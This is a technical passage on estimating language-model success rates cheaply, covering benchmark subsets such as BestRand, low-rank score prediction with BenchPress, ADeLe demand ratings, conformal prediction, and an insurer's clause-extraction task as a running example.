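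Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, looked at why a random set of items occasionally gives a very bad estimate. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If a set happens to be too easy, nearly every model's score on it is too high, and testing more models does not average this error away. Their remedy, BestRand, uses a few older models to avoid such sets:

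1. Draw a random pool of items, four times as many as the final set will contain, and run five older "probe" models on it.
2. Draw 128 random sets of the required size from the pool.
3. Choose the set on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.
4. Run the target models on that set and take the plain average.

The probe models affect which items are used but not how the answers are converted into a score. If their results are unrelated to the target's, the chosen set is just another random set. BestRand is therefore robust to new models for much the same reason as AIPW.

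Across 44 text benchmarks and six subset sizes, from 2% to 50% of the items, BestRand had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for plain random subsets. On ten agent benchmarks, the average errors were larger, at 5.4 points for BestRand and 6.1 for random subsets. With only 2% of the items, they rose to 11.9 and 13.3. A major reason is that several agent benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench, for example, has 89 tasks, so 2% is about two tasks. Testing on a subset would save the most money on agent benchmarks, because each task takes many steps, but these benchmarks often have too few tasks for it to work well.

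BestRand kept its advantage when the target models were stronger or newer than the probe models. When the probes came from the lower-scoring 75% of models and the targets from the top 25%, its average error with a fifth of the items was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for random sets. The figures were the same when the probes were older than all the targets. In both tests, every method that fitted a predictor or clusters to past results did worse than random sets. Ling and colleagues gave all the methods only five source models in their main experiments, which favours BestRand over methods that need more data. They also didn't compare BestRand with AIPW.

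BestRand barely changed the ranking of models. On the agent benchmarks, with a fifth of the items, BestRand and random sets both had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the full results. This is expected because a set that is too easy raises most models' scores together and leaves their order much the same. BestRand is more useful to a deployer who needs to know whether a model reaches a required score than to one who only wants to pick the best model.

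### Evaluating the newest model

Deployers often buy the newest model, and older models' results are least informative about a model stronger than all of them. The methods that save the most effort on models similar to the older ones are therefore the riskiest for many purchases.

Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression tends to underestimate the scores of the strongest models and overestimate those of the weakest. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 marked policies and full results from older models, which average 50% on them, and tests a new model on only 50 of the policies to save time. In the earlier example, the regression predicted 73% for a model with a true score of 85%. If the insurer requires 75%, it would wrongly reject that model.

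As a simple precaution, the insurer can first check the plain average of the tested items. If it is near or above the best source model's full score, the insurer should use the plain average or AIPW. Adding a few recent, strong models to the sources would also help by making prediction closer to interpolation. If the new model is well within the range of the older ones, the regression is a reasonable choice and can save a lot of testing.

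Even AIPW requires the source models' results on every item, and its gain for stronger targets was modest. A deployer using the plain average could match a 12.6% reduction in error with about 31% more items, or 66 instead of 50. If the source results aren't already available, running the 16 extra items will usually take less work than producing those results.

### A benchmark's average and a new task

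These experiments measure how well a method predicts the target model's average score on a full benchmark from its results on a few of the benchmark's items. A perfect method would give the insurer the 85% headline score that the developer has already published, but the model's success rate on exclusion clauses would remain as uncertain as before.

The insurer can therefore gain little, because tau is larger than the sampling error in S. If tau is 10 points, the typical error in using S to estimate p is about 11 points when S comes from 50 random items and 10 points when it comes from the whole benchmark.

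Compression can also remove information the insurer needs. A set of 100 MMLU items may be enough to predict the overall score, but it averages fewer than two items per subject. That is far too few to measure the model's score on the subjects closest to insurance or to reweight the subjects to match the insurer's work.

To estimate p with the same methods, the insurer would have to draw the test items from its own policies. It can apply the AIPW correction to local tests built this way.

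## Predicting one benchmark score from other published scores

Benchmark compression requires a new model's answers to at least some of a benchmark's items, but deployers often have only published averages, such as the scores on 40 benchmarks listed in a model's announcement. Several research groups have tested whether such averages are enough to predict the model's score on another benchmark. If they are, an insurer with its own set of marked policies might be able to predict a new model's score on those policies before running the model.

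These studies are observational, meaning researchers collect existing scores instead of running every model under the same conditions. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are usually empty, because no developer runs every benchmark. To test a prediction method, they hide some known scores, predict them from the rest and measure the error.

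### A few factors behind many scores

A model's score on one benchmark can be predicted from its scores on others because models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on one benchmark and 40%, 55% and 70% on another. Each 10-point increase on the first benchmark comes with a 15-point increase on the second, so if a fourth model scores 76% on the first, its predicted score on the second is 64%. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, one number per model is enough to reproduce both columns, given a starting level and a slope for each benchmark. A table has low-rank structure if a few such numbers per model, called factors, reproduce nearly all of its columns. The rank is the number of factors.

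In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance between models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

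Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found one general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, rather than the four groups of abilities they expected. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different tests of mental ability. They acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor.

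Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one factor explained nearly 80% of the variance in 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks, and three together explained about 97%. They used the three factors to predict scores on other tasks, and accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

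In 2025 Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI found two factors in benchmark scores, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, describe as general capability and a remainder specific to a model's provider.

### How BenchPress fills the table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research developed a prediction method called BenchPress. They collected scores from model announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, then dropped models and benchmarks with too few scores. The final table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and its 2,604 known scores fill 23% of the cells. Developers and third parties produced these scores with different prompts, settings and testing software. Changing the software alone can move a score by more than 5 points, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

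BenchPress works as follows:

1. Convert each percentage score to a logit.
2. Rescale each benchmark's column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit this formula to the known scores and use it to fill the empty cells:

   predicted score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2.

4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into percentages.

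The offsets measure how far a model's or a benchmark's known scores are from the overall average. The numbers u_1 and u_2 are the model's values on the two factors, and v_1 and v_2 are the benchmark's weights on them. Alternating least squares finds these four numbers. Like the fitting procedure for item response theory, it switches between estimating the models' values and the benchmarks' weights until the estimates settle. As in ridge regression, it penalises large values.

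Suppose models average a logit of 1.0 on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.8. After rescaling, the overall level and the benchmark offset are close to zero, so for a model with an offset of 0.9 standard deviations, the predicted logit would be 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72, or a score of 85%. If the model is weak at the kind of work this benchmark emphasises, its factor terms might be 0.2 and −0.8. The total would then be 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.3 standard deviations, and the predicted score would be 78%.

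Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two factors because the error on hidden scores was lowest with two and rose with more. Two factors also worked best for logit scores when they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores. In small parts of the table with no empty cells, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence, because none of these parts was large enough to have more than seven factors. One covered only six models, which can differ in at most five independent ways.

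The first factor is close to a model's average score. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web research and competition mathematics.

The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for predicting each benchmark's average. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, the predictions put them in the right order 92% of the time. With an updated table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. The median error was 2.9 points on each of two tables built from other public collections, but scores in those tables were easier to predict. Guessing the median score on each benchmark gave errors of 4.1 and 7.0 points there.

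Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 points with them, though it may have remembered some of the published scores.

These tests can check predictions only against published scores. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so unpublished scores may be harder to predict than the published ones that researchers hid for the tests.

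### Newly released models

A deployer considering a new model has to predict its scores using a table of older models' scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models, predicting each one's other scores from only older models' scores and one, five or ten of its own, chosen at random. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure is too optimistic, because the calculation includes the known scores as predictions with zero error. The table has 21 scores for Grok 3 Beta, for example. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. That is how the model's reported error came to be only 0.5 points. The zeros matter least for the three models with more than 60 scores:

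| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

A typical error of 4 to 6 points with ten known scores is therefore more realistic. Developers of leading models now often publish dozens of scores, so deployers will usually know enough about the model and are more likely to lack information about the benchmark whose score they want to predict.

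### Which predictions to trust

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on prediction error. Benchmarks were harder to predict if they had few known scores, widely spread scores or no other closely correlated benchmark in the table. Models were harder to predict if they had few known scores, low scores or no close match among the other models. Errors were also larger for models without step-by-step reasoning, and when the table contained only much older models.

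Removing all the other benchmarks on the same topic made no clear difference. The best public predictor of success on exclusion clauses might therefore be a benchmark unrelated to contracts, as long as models' scores on it rise and fall with their scores on the insurer's task.

However, such a match can easily occur by chance. Scores on GDPval, which tests work tasks from many occupations, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. If the insurer tested five models and compared their results with 133 unrelated benchmarks, it could expect about nine correlations of at least 0.85, positive or negative, by chance.

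Half the errors are larger than the median of 4.6 points. If errors followed a normal curve, 90% of them would be within about 11 points. BenchPress's 90% intervals are wider, extending about 13.5 points either side of the prediction, so the interval for a predicted score of 85% runs from about 71% to 99%. BenchPress sets this width with conformal prediction, which uses the errors on other known scores. If the model's true success rate were 85%, the insurer could get a 90% interval of the same width by testing it on about 19 policies.

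The typical error, as a percentage of the true score, varies about fortyfold across the 84 models. Some of this variation comes from differences in the scores themselves, since a miss of 3 points is 30% of a score of 10 but less than 4% of a score of 80. Most models are fairly predictable, with a median typical error of 7.6%, but for 10 of the 84 it is about 15% or more.

To identify the safer predictions, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks to estimate each prediction's error from the disagreement between several prediction methods and the amount of relevant data in the table. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, and 2.5 points for the lowest 40%. A deployer could accept these predictions and run the benchmark in the other cases. They would probably have to run a new private task, because it would have few known scores.

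### The dispute over the number of factors

Other researchers doubt that one, two or three factors can describe what language models can do. The ADeLe Team (2026) argues in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* that the small number of factors comes from the choice of models and benchmarks. The team's evaluation method rates items on 18 abilities defined in advance.

Factor analysis can detect only abilities on which models differ. If every model in the table can follow a simple instruction, or none can plan a month-long project, no factor will represent that ability. The number of factors can therefore change with each generation of models. The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work, and Burnham's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. The ADeLe Team see a contradiction between models having one to three underlying abilities and being "jagged", meaning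 strong on some tasks and weak on others.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. Its authors accept this as evidence of a general capability but also conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

The best argument for low-rank structure is that it predicts scores. In a table that included coding, mathematics, images, long documents and tool use, two factors predicted hidden scores better than three or more did. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first factor, so that factor does not depend on one group of tests. Low rank is also compatible with very uneven scores. Two factors can reproduce a model's scores of 95% on one benchmark and 20% on another, as long as other models also score much lower on the second. Unevenness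 is difficult to reproduce with two factors only when it is peculiar to a few models.

The number of factors that predicts best may differ from the number of abilities models have. BenchPress's table averages 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark, which may be too few to estimate more factors accurately even if they exist.

The number of factors also depends on the statistical model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and a standard test suggested five factors. With plain scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. With logits, the three largest accounted for about 41%, 37% and 14%. The models' size explains part of the dominant factor in the plain scores, but not all of it. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell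 from 0.64 to 0.48.

The size of the errors that the factors leave matters more to a deployer than the number of factors. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the standard deviation of models' scores on a test averaged 20 points. If factors explain 90% of the variance on such a test, the errors have a standard deviation of 20 × √0.1, or about 6 points. If they explain 66%, it is about 12 points. So a few factors can account for most of the difference between weak and strong models and still give a poor prediction of a particular model's score on a particular task. An insurer usually chooses among strong models with similar general ability, where these remaining differences matter more.

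Prediction accuracy varied widely between tasks when Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task and used it to predict the highest 20%. The typical error was about 0.3 logits for "Penguins in a Table" but 2.4 for "Temporal Sequences". For a model with a true success rate of 85%, underestimates of these sizes would give predictions of about 81% and 33%. Both tasks come from the same collection, so even if the insurer's task were closely related to public benchmarks, the prediction might not be accurate.

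On balance, the evidence supports using a few factors to estimate missing scores in a table of public benchmarks. It does not show that a company's private tasks would follow the same pattern. The ADeLe Team's objection about narrow benchmarks matters most here.

### Adding a private task to the table

No public table reports scores on the insurer's task. BenchPress can estimate a new model's factor values from its published scores, but estimating the task's difficulty and factor weights requires other models' results on the insurer's policies, as it does in item response theory.

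Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how many models a column needs. They took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, hid most of the scores in one column at a time and predicted ten of them:

| Models with known scores on the benchmark | Median error | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 32 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 25 points |
| 15 | 4.9 points | 23 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 23 points |

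Most of the improvement comes from the first ten models, but the choice of models also matters. Ruan and colleagues selected 12 of their 47 models that together covered the range of abilities, and these gave predictions almost as accurate as the full set. Random selections of 12 gave much less accurate predictions. This selection method requires only public benchmark scores, so the insurer could use it before running any models on its own policies.

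With ten models, the 80% interval of 25 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10 points, if errors are roughly normal. The insurer's direct test of the new model has about the same standard error and requires marking only 20 outputs, one for each policy. Building the column would require marking 200, because ten models would each be tested on 20 policies. The predictions would probably be less accurate than the table suggests, because each score in the insurer's column would come from 20 policies, while many public benchmarks have hundreds of items.

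Once the column exists, the insurer could replace the family average in the shrinkage formula with the prediction for each new model. If the prediction and the direct test each had a standard error of 10 points and their errors were independent, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 7. To keep the errors close to independent, the insurer would have to test the new model on different policies from those it used to build the column. Otherwise, an unusually easy set of policies would make both estimates too high.

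The insurer would also need to add recent models to the column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that Ruan and colleagues' method is better suited than BenchPress to a new model that is much stronger than any in the table. However, that method needs a set of benchmarks on which nearly all the models have scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted it to their sparse table, its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress.

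## Predicting success from the features of a task

The insurer would have to grade outputs from about ten models to add its own task to a table of scores. Predicting success before anyone has graded an output would take less work. The prediction can use ratings of how demanding each item is, a written description of the test, or the new model's ungraded outputs.

### Rating what each item demands

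The best-developed method of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating an item's demands from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. A further measure, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100, with 100 for a fully open-ended question.

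GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers rated a sample of 900 items themselves, and GPT-4o's average agreement with the levels they settled on was 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. This is meant to make a 3 on one rubric comparable to a 3 on another. But nobody has calibrated the levels on real people, and some examples fit badly. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 in social cognition for a false-belief puzzle that most children solve by about age five.

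Unlike difficulties fitted from responses, these levels do not depend on which models have already attempted an item. The insurer could therefore rate policies that no model has seen:

1. Give a language model each policy with the extraction prompt and one rubric at a time. A long bespoke policy might get 4 for attention and scanning, 3 for verbal comprehension, 3 for legal knowledge and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Its unguessability would be close to 100.
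2. Run the candidate model on the ADeLe items and record which ones it gets right, unless someone has already published these results.
3. Train an assessor on the results. An assessor is a small predictor that takes an item's demand levels and returns the model's chance of success. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Fitting and testing one takes seconds on a laptop.
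4. Apply the assessor to the levels of all the policies and average the predictions.

Suppose the assessor gives the model a 93% chance of success on standard policies, 82% on amended ones and 70% on bespoke ones. If the insurer's mix is 20%, 30% and 50% respectively, the predicted overall success rate is 78%.

The second step also produces an ability profile. For each rubric, a model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. Adding many copies of the hardest items would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

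The profiles for 15 models help explain why scores on similar-sounding benchmarks differ. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item needs level 2 in quantitative reasoning, while the hard OlymMATH items need around level 4 or 5 on some rubrics. An insurer could compare its policies with a public contract benchmark in the same way before relying on the benchmark's score.

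The insurer would need the trained assessor to turn a profile into a success rate. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried a fixed formula instead, which converts each gap between ability and demand into a probability, adds a term for guessing and combines all 19 numbers. It ranked items fairly well, but its probabilities were off by an average of 11 percentage points. For an open-ended item the guessing term is zero, so the version that ranked items best cannot predict a probability above (18/19)⁴, or 81%, however able the model is.

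### Calibration and discrimination

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on held-out items from familiar tasks, and on entire tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data. They measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that the assessor ranks a success above a failure. They measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of items the model got right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each band.

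The table compares the full set of demand levels with a simple alternative from the supplement, in which GPT-4o rated each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5:

| Test | AUC, demand levels | Calibration error | AUC, single rating | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.73 | under 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

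Two other assessors worked from the text of the question. One used embeddings (numerical summaries of the words), and the other was a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. On familiar tasks, the Llama assessor ranked items about as well as the demand levels did, but its calibration error was 0.04, and the embedding assessor's was 0.03. On new tasks, the Llama assessor had an AUC of 0.79 and the embedding assessor 0.74, and both did much worse on new benchmarks. They probably rely on wording specific to certain benchmarks, whereas a demand level is supposed to mean the same thing on all of them.

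The insurer needs calibration more than discrimination because it estimates p by averaging the predictions, and AUC depends only on their order. The average prediction can't be further from the true success rate than the calibration error, because positive and negative gaps in the ten bands can cancel when added up. On the items tested, a calibration error of 0.04 means the average was within 4 points of the true rate. If 4 points were also the typical error on the insurer's task, the prediction would be as accurate as an estimate from about 80 local tests.

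The error on one narrow task is likely to be larger, though. An assessor whose predictions are 10 points too high on one benchmark and 10 points too low on another can look perfectly calibrated when the two are pooled. A deployer would learn more from the gap between predicted and actual success on each new benchmark separately.

The ADeLe items are also less ambiguous and easier to grade than most real work. Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks with long outputs or several valid answers. They then removed the 16% of items that GPT-4o judged mislabelled, subjective or ambiguous, and about 12% of the rest because two model graders did not clearly agree on whether an answer was right. This filtering makes sense for building a measuring instrument, but it would probably have removed a clause whose boundaries two underwriters would draw differently.

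Success is also harder to predict for strong models. With demand levels from DeepSeek-V3, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. An assessor learns from failures, and o1 got 84% of the items right, which leaves about 2,500 failures. A model that got 98% right would leave about 320. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the set has few items at level 5 or above, so assessors for current models would need harder items.

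Discrimination is useful for deciding which policies staff should check. But the published AUCs come from items ranging from simple date arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. An assessor that used only unusualness, bundling and unguessability had an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The insurer's policies would all have about the same unguessability, so that measure could not help rank them. Ranking items within one narrow task is probably harder than the table suggests.

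The ADeLe Team's summary for Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The matching figure in the *Nature* article is an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUC is not the share of predictions that were right.

Levels from DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download and run, worked almost as well as GPT-4o's (an average AUC of 0.74 on new benchmarks). An insurer that can't send policies to an outside company could therefore rate them on its own computers.

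### Predicting a score from a written description

A deployer could also describe the planned test to a language model and ask what score to expect. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, a language model described the task, the data, the prompt and the scoring rule, leaving out the dataset's name and any results. Other models then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

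GPT-5 was the best predictor, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Expert intuition helped little in a small pilot, where seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

If the errors follow a normal curve, an average error of 14.8 points corresponds to a standard error of about 18.5 points. For a success rate near 70%, six local tests would give an equally accurate estimate. Combining the prediction with the insurer's 20 results would reduce the standard error only from 10 points to about 9. The headline score is probably a better starting point, since its typical error is about 10 points if tau is 10. This comparison puts GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage, because Park and colleagues' tasks were far more varied than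 a family of extraction tasks.

Letting GPT-5 search the research literature reduced its average error from 14.7 to 14.0 points, but the search tool made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, slightly worse. Park and colleagues first tried GPT-5's built-in web search, but an audit found that it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they replaced it with a tool that excluded the papers each score came from.

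A model could also do well by remembering published scores from its training data. This does not seem to explain most of GPT-5's success, because its error was no larger on the 2025 results, which appeared after its training data ended. Park and colleagues also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. The average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. The error was 9.3 points on the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 was most confident.

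Park and colleagues examined the 100 worst predictions of accuracy scores and attributed 32% of them to underestimating how mistakes compound over several steps. If extracting a clause takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time. They attributed another 34% to predicting scores too close to what random guessing would get.

Descriptions are more useful for comparisons. GPT-5 did much better than chance at predicting which of two parts of the same dataset would have the higher score, especially when the real gap was large. An insurer could use such predictions to decide which types of policy to test first, but not to approve a model.

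### Signals in ungraded outputs

Running the model on the insurer's own policies provides more information, even if nobody grades the results. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied whether ungraded outputs show how well a model is doing. They had four language models estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for rows from 31 tables, on subjects such as finance and medicine, without seeing any solved examples. They created 285 more tasks by hiding other columns and having the models predict each one from the rest.

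Here AUC measures how well the language model itself ranks the rows. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72, but the results ranged from above 0.9 on some tasks to no better than chance on others. Ren and colleagues compared several signals that might reveal which tasks were which:

- **Self-assessment:** the model reads a description of the task and predicts its own AUC or rates its confidence. These ratings were comparatively unreliable.
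- **Distribution of outputs:** the researchers measure how close the model's probabilities are to 0 or 1, and how much its answers vary from row to row. Signals of this kind were much more informative. One reason to expect this is that a failing model often gives nearly the same answer for every row.
- **Related columns:** the researchers test the model on columns whose values they already know. Success on these often did not carry over to a new column.

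The insurer could adapt the second signal by counting the clauses the model extracts from each policy. If the model returns the same four exclusions for almost every policy, something is probably wrong, and the insurer can notice this without grading any outputs.

The result for related columns matters to any deployer that relies on earlier tests of similar tasks. Only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between tables, and the other 81% was between columns of the same table. With that split, a model's average AUC on eight columns of a table would correlate at only about 0.35 with its AUC on a ninth. However, some columns are hard to predict from the others. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of a conventional method trained on labelled data, the share of variance between tables rose to 53%. Extraction has less of this unpredictability because a policy's exclusions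 are written in its text. The insurer's eight earlier extraction tasks should therefore be more informative than eight columns of a table.

The models' probabilities for single rows were poorly calibrated. On many tasks they were too high or too low almost throughout, and the median calibration error for GPT-4o mini was 0.24. More extreme probabilities were still more likely to point to the right answer, but mainly on tasks the model was already good at. Confidence is therefore less informative on tasks the model does poorly, where a deployer most needs a warning.

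### Older methods based on confidence and agreement

Before language models became common, researchers developed several ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. The simplest is to average its confidence in its answers, which works if the classifier is well calibrated on the new data. A refinement called average thresholded confidence corrects for general overconfidence. Suppose a model gets 85% of a benchmark's items right. The method finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 85% of all the items, say 0.8. If the model's confidence is above 0.8 on only 74% of the insurer's policies, the estimated success rate there is 74%.

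This correction assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on both sets. Ren and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because the direction and size of the miscalibration changed from task to task. In earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues, an assessor predicted success on more than 100 BIG-bench tasks more accurately than the models' own confidence did.

Another group of methods uses agreement between models. If two models each succeed with probability p, make independent errors and never give the same wrong answer, they agree on a fraction p² of the items. Agreement on 64% of policies would then imply a success rate of 80%.

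But language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so their errors are not independent. Suppose two models each read 70% of the policies correctly. They are both right on 60% and give the same wrong answer on 15%, so they agree on 75%. The formula would put their success rate at √0.75, or about 87%. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even less informative, because the runs will agree perfectly if the model misreads a policy the same way every time.

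Disagreement is still useful as a warning. If two models extract different clauses from a policy, at least one of them is wrong.

### Changes that ungraded data cannot reveal

All these methods use other tasks to estimate how some feature relates to success, and they depend on the same relation holding for the insurer's policies. The feature may be a demand level, a phrase in a description, a confidence score or agreement between two models. Even small changes to a task can make the relation fail. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar wordings of a question would usually get the same demand levels, even when a model answers them differently.

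As with concept shift, only graded outputs can show that the relation has changed. Without them, any method must give the same estimate for two insurers with identical policies, prompts, test descriptions and model outputs, even if only one counts a cap on payments as an exclusion.

The predictions can still make those graded outputs more informative. The insurer can use the assessor's predictions as proxy scores in the prediction-powered formula.

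The graded sample corrects for predictions that are too high or too low overall, so the assessor's calibration no longer matters much and the benefit depends on its discrimination. If the assessor had an AUC of 0.75 on the insurer's policies, its predictions would correlate at about 0.4 with the results. With the best weighting, that would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 16%, the same gain as grading four more policies.

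## Conformal prediction: intervals with guaranteed coverage

An assessor might predict a 78% success rate on exclusion clauses, but the insurer also needs to know how far off such predictions tend to be. The intervals around shrunken estimates indicate this, based on the assumption that success rates follow a roughly normal curve. Conformal prediction replaces that assumption with a record of past errors, and it can put an interval around any method's predictions. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed it in the late 1990s.

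### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a developer has measured a model's success rate on 199 tasks and wants an interval for one more:

1. Set aside 99 of the tasks at random as a calibration set. Use the other 100 to build a rule that predicts a success rate from the features of a task.
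2. Apply the rule to the 99 calibration tasks and record the size of each error.
3. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest error. In general, with n calibration cases, the rank is (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up.
4. Attach that error to either side of the next prediction. If it is 14 points and the rule predicts 80%, the interval runs from 66% to 94%.

This works because the new task's unknown error is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, when grouped with the 99 known errors, provided the new task could equally well have been any of the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the known errors, so the interval contains the true value.

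The argument does not depend on how accurate the prediction rule is. A poor rule makes larger errors and so produces wider intervals, but these still have 90% coverage.

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) says that the predictive model does not have to be correct, but the calibration errors have to represent those that will occur in deployment. If the developer calibrates on tasks where it already knew the model did well, the intervals will be too narrow for other tasks.

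The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage from any one set is typically between 88% and 92%. With only nine, coverage has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points and a 13% chance of being below 80%.

### Calibrating on items

The calibration cases can be either individual items from one task or whole tasks. Calibrating on items helps a deployer decide what to do with individual outputs.

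Suppose the insurer also wants the model to sort each exclusion into one of ten categories, such as flood damage or wear and tear, and the model gives each category a probability. Staff mark 20 examples. The error score for each example is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right category. For 90% coverage, the rank is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19. If the 19th smallest score is 0.85, the answer set for a new clause consists of every category with a probability of at least 15%. On average, at least 90% of these sets will contain the right category.

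A set with one category is as convenient as an ordinary answer, while a set with six helps little. But the insurer cannot assume that one-category sets are right 90% of the time, because the guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes. One-category sets could be right only 80% of the time if the larger sets nearly always contained the right answer.

An abstention rule directly controls the error rate among accepted answers. The insurer accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is above a cut-off, and staff handle the rest. To choose the cut-off, the insurer starts with a strict one and loosens it in steps. At each step, it counts the wrong answers among the marked examples above the cut-off and calculates an upper limit for the error rate with, say, 90% confidence. It keeps the last cut-off before the limit exceeds 10%. Even with no wrong answers, the limit is below 10% only if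 at least 22 marked examples are above the cut-off, so 20 marked examples are too few.

For extracting exclusion clauses, the main danger is missing one. Conformal risk control can limit the average share of exclusions missed. The model gives each passage a probability of being an exclusion, and the system flags every passage above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off flags more passages, so the share missed can only fall or stay the same. To keep the expected share below α, the insurer picks the highest cut-off at which the average share missed on n marked policies is at most

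α − (1 − α) / n.

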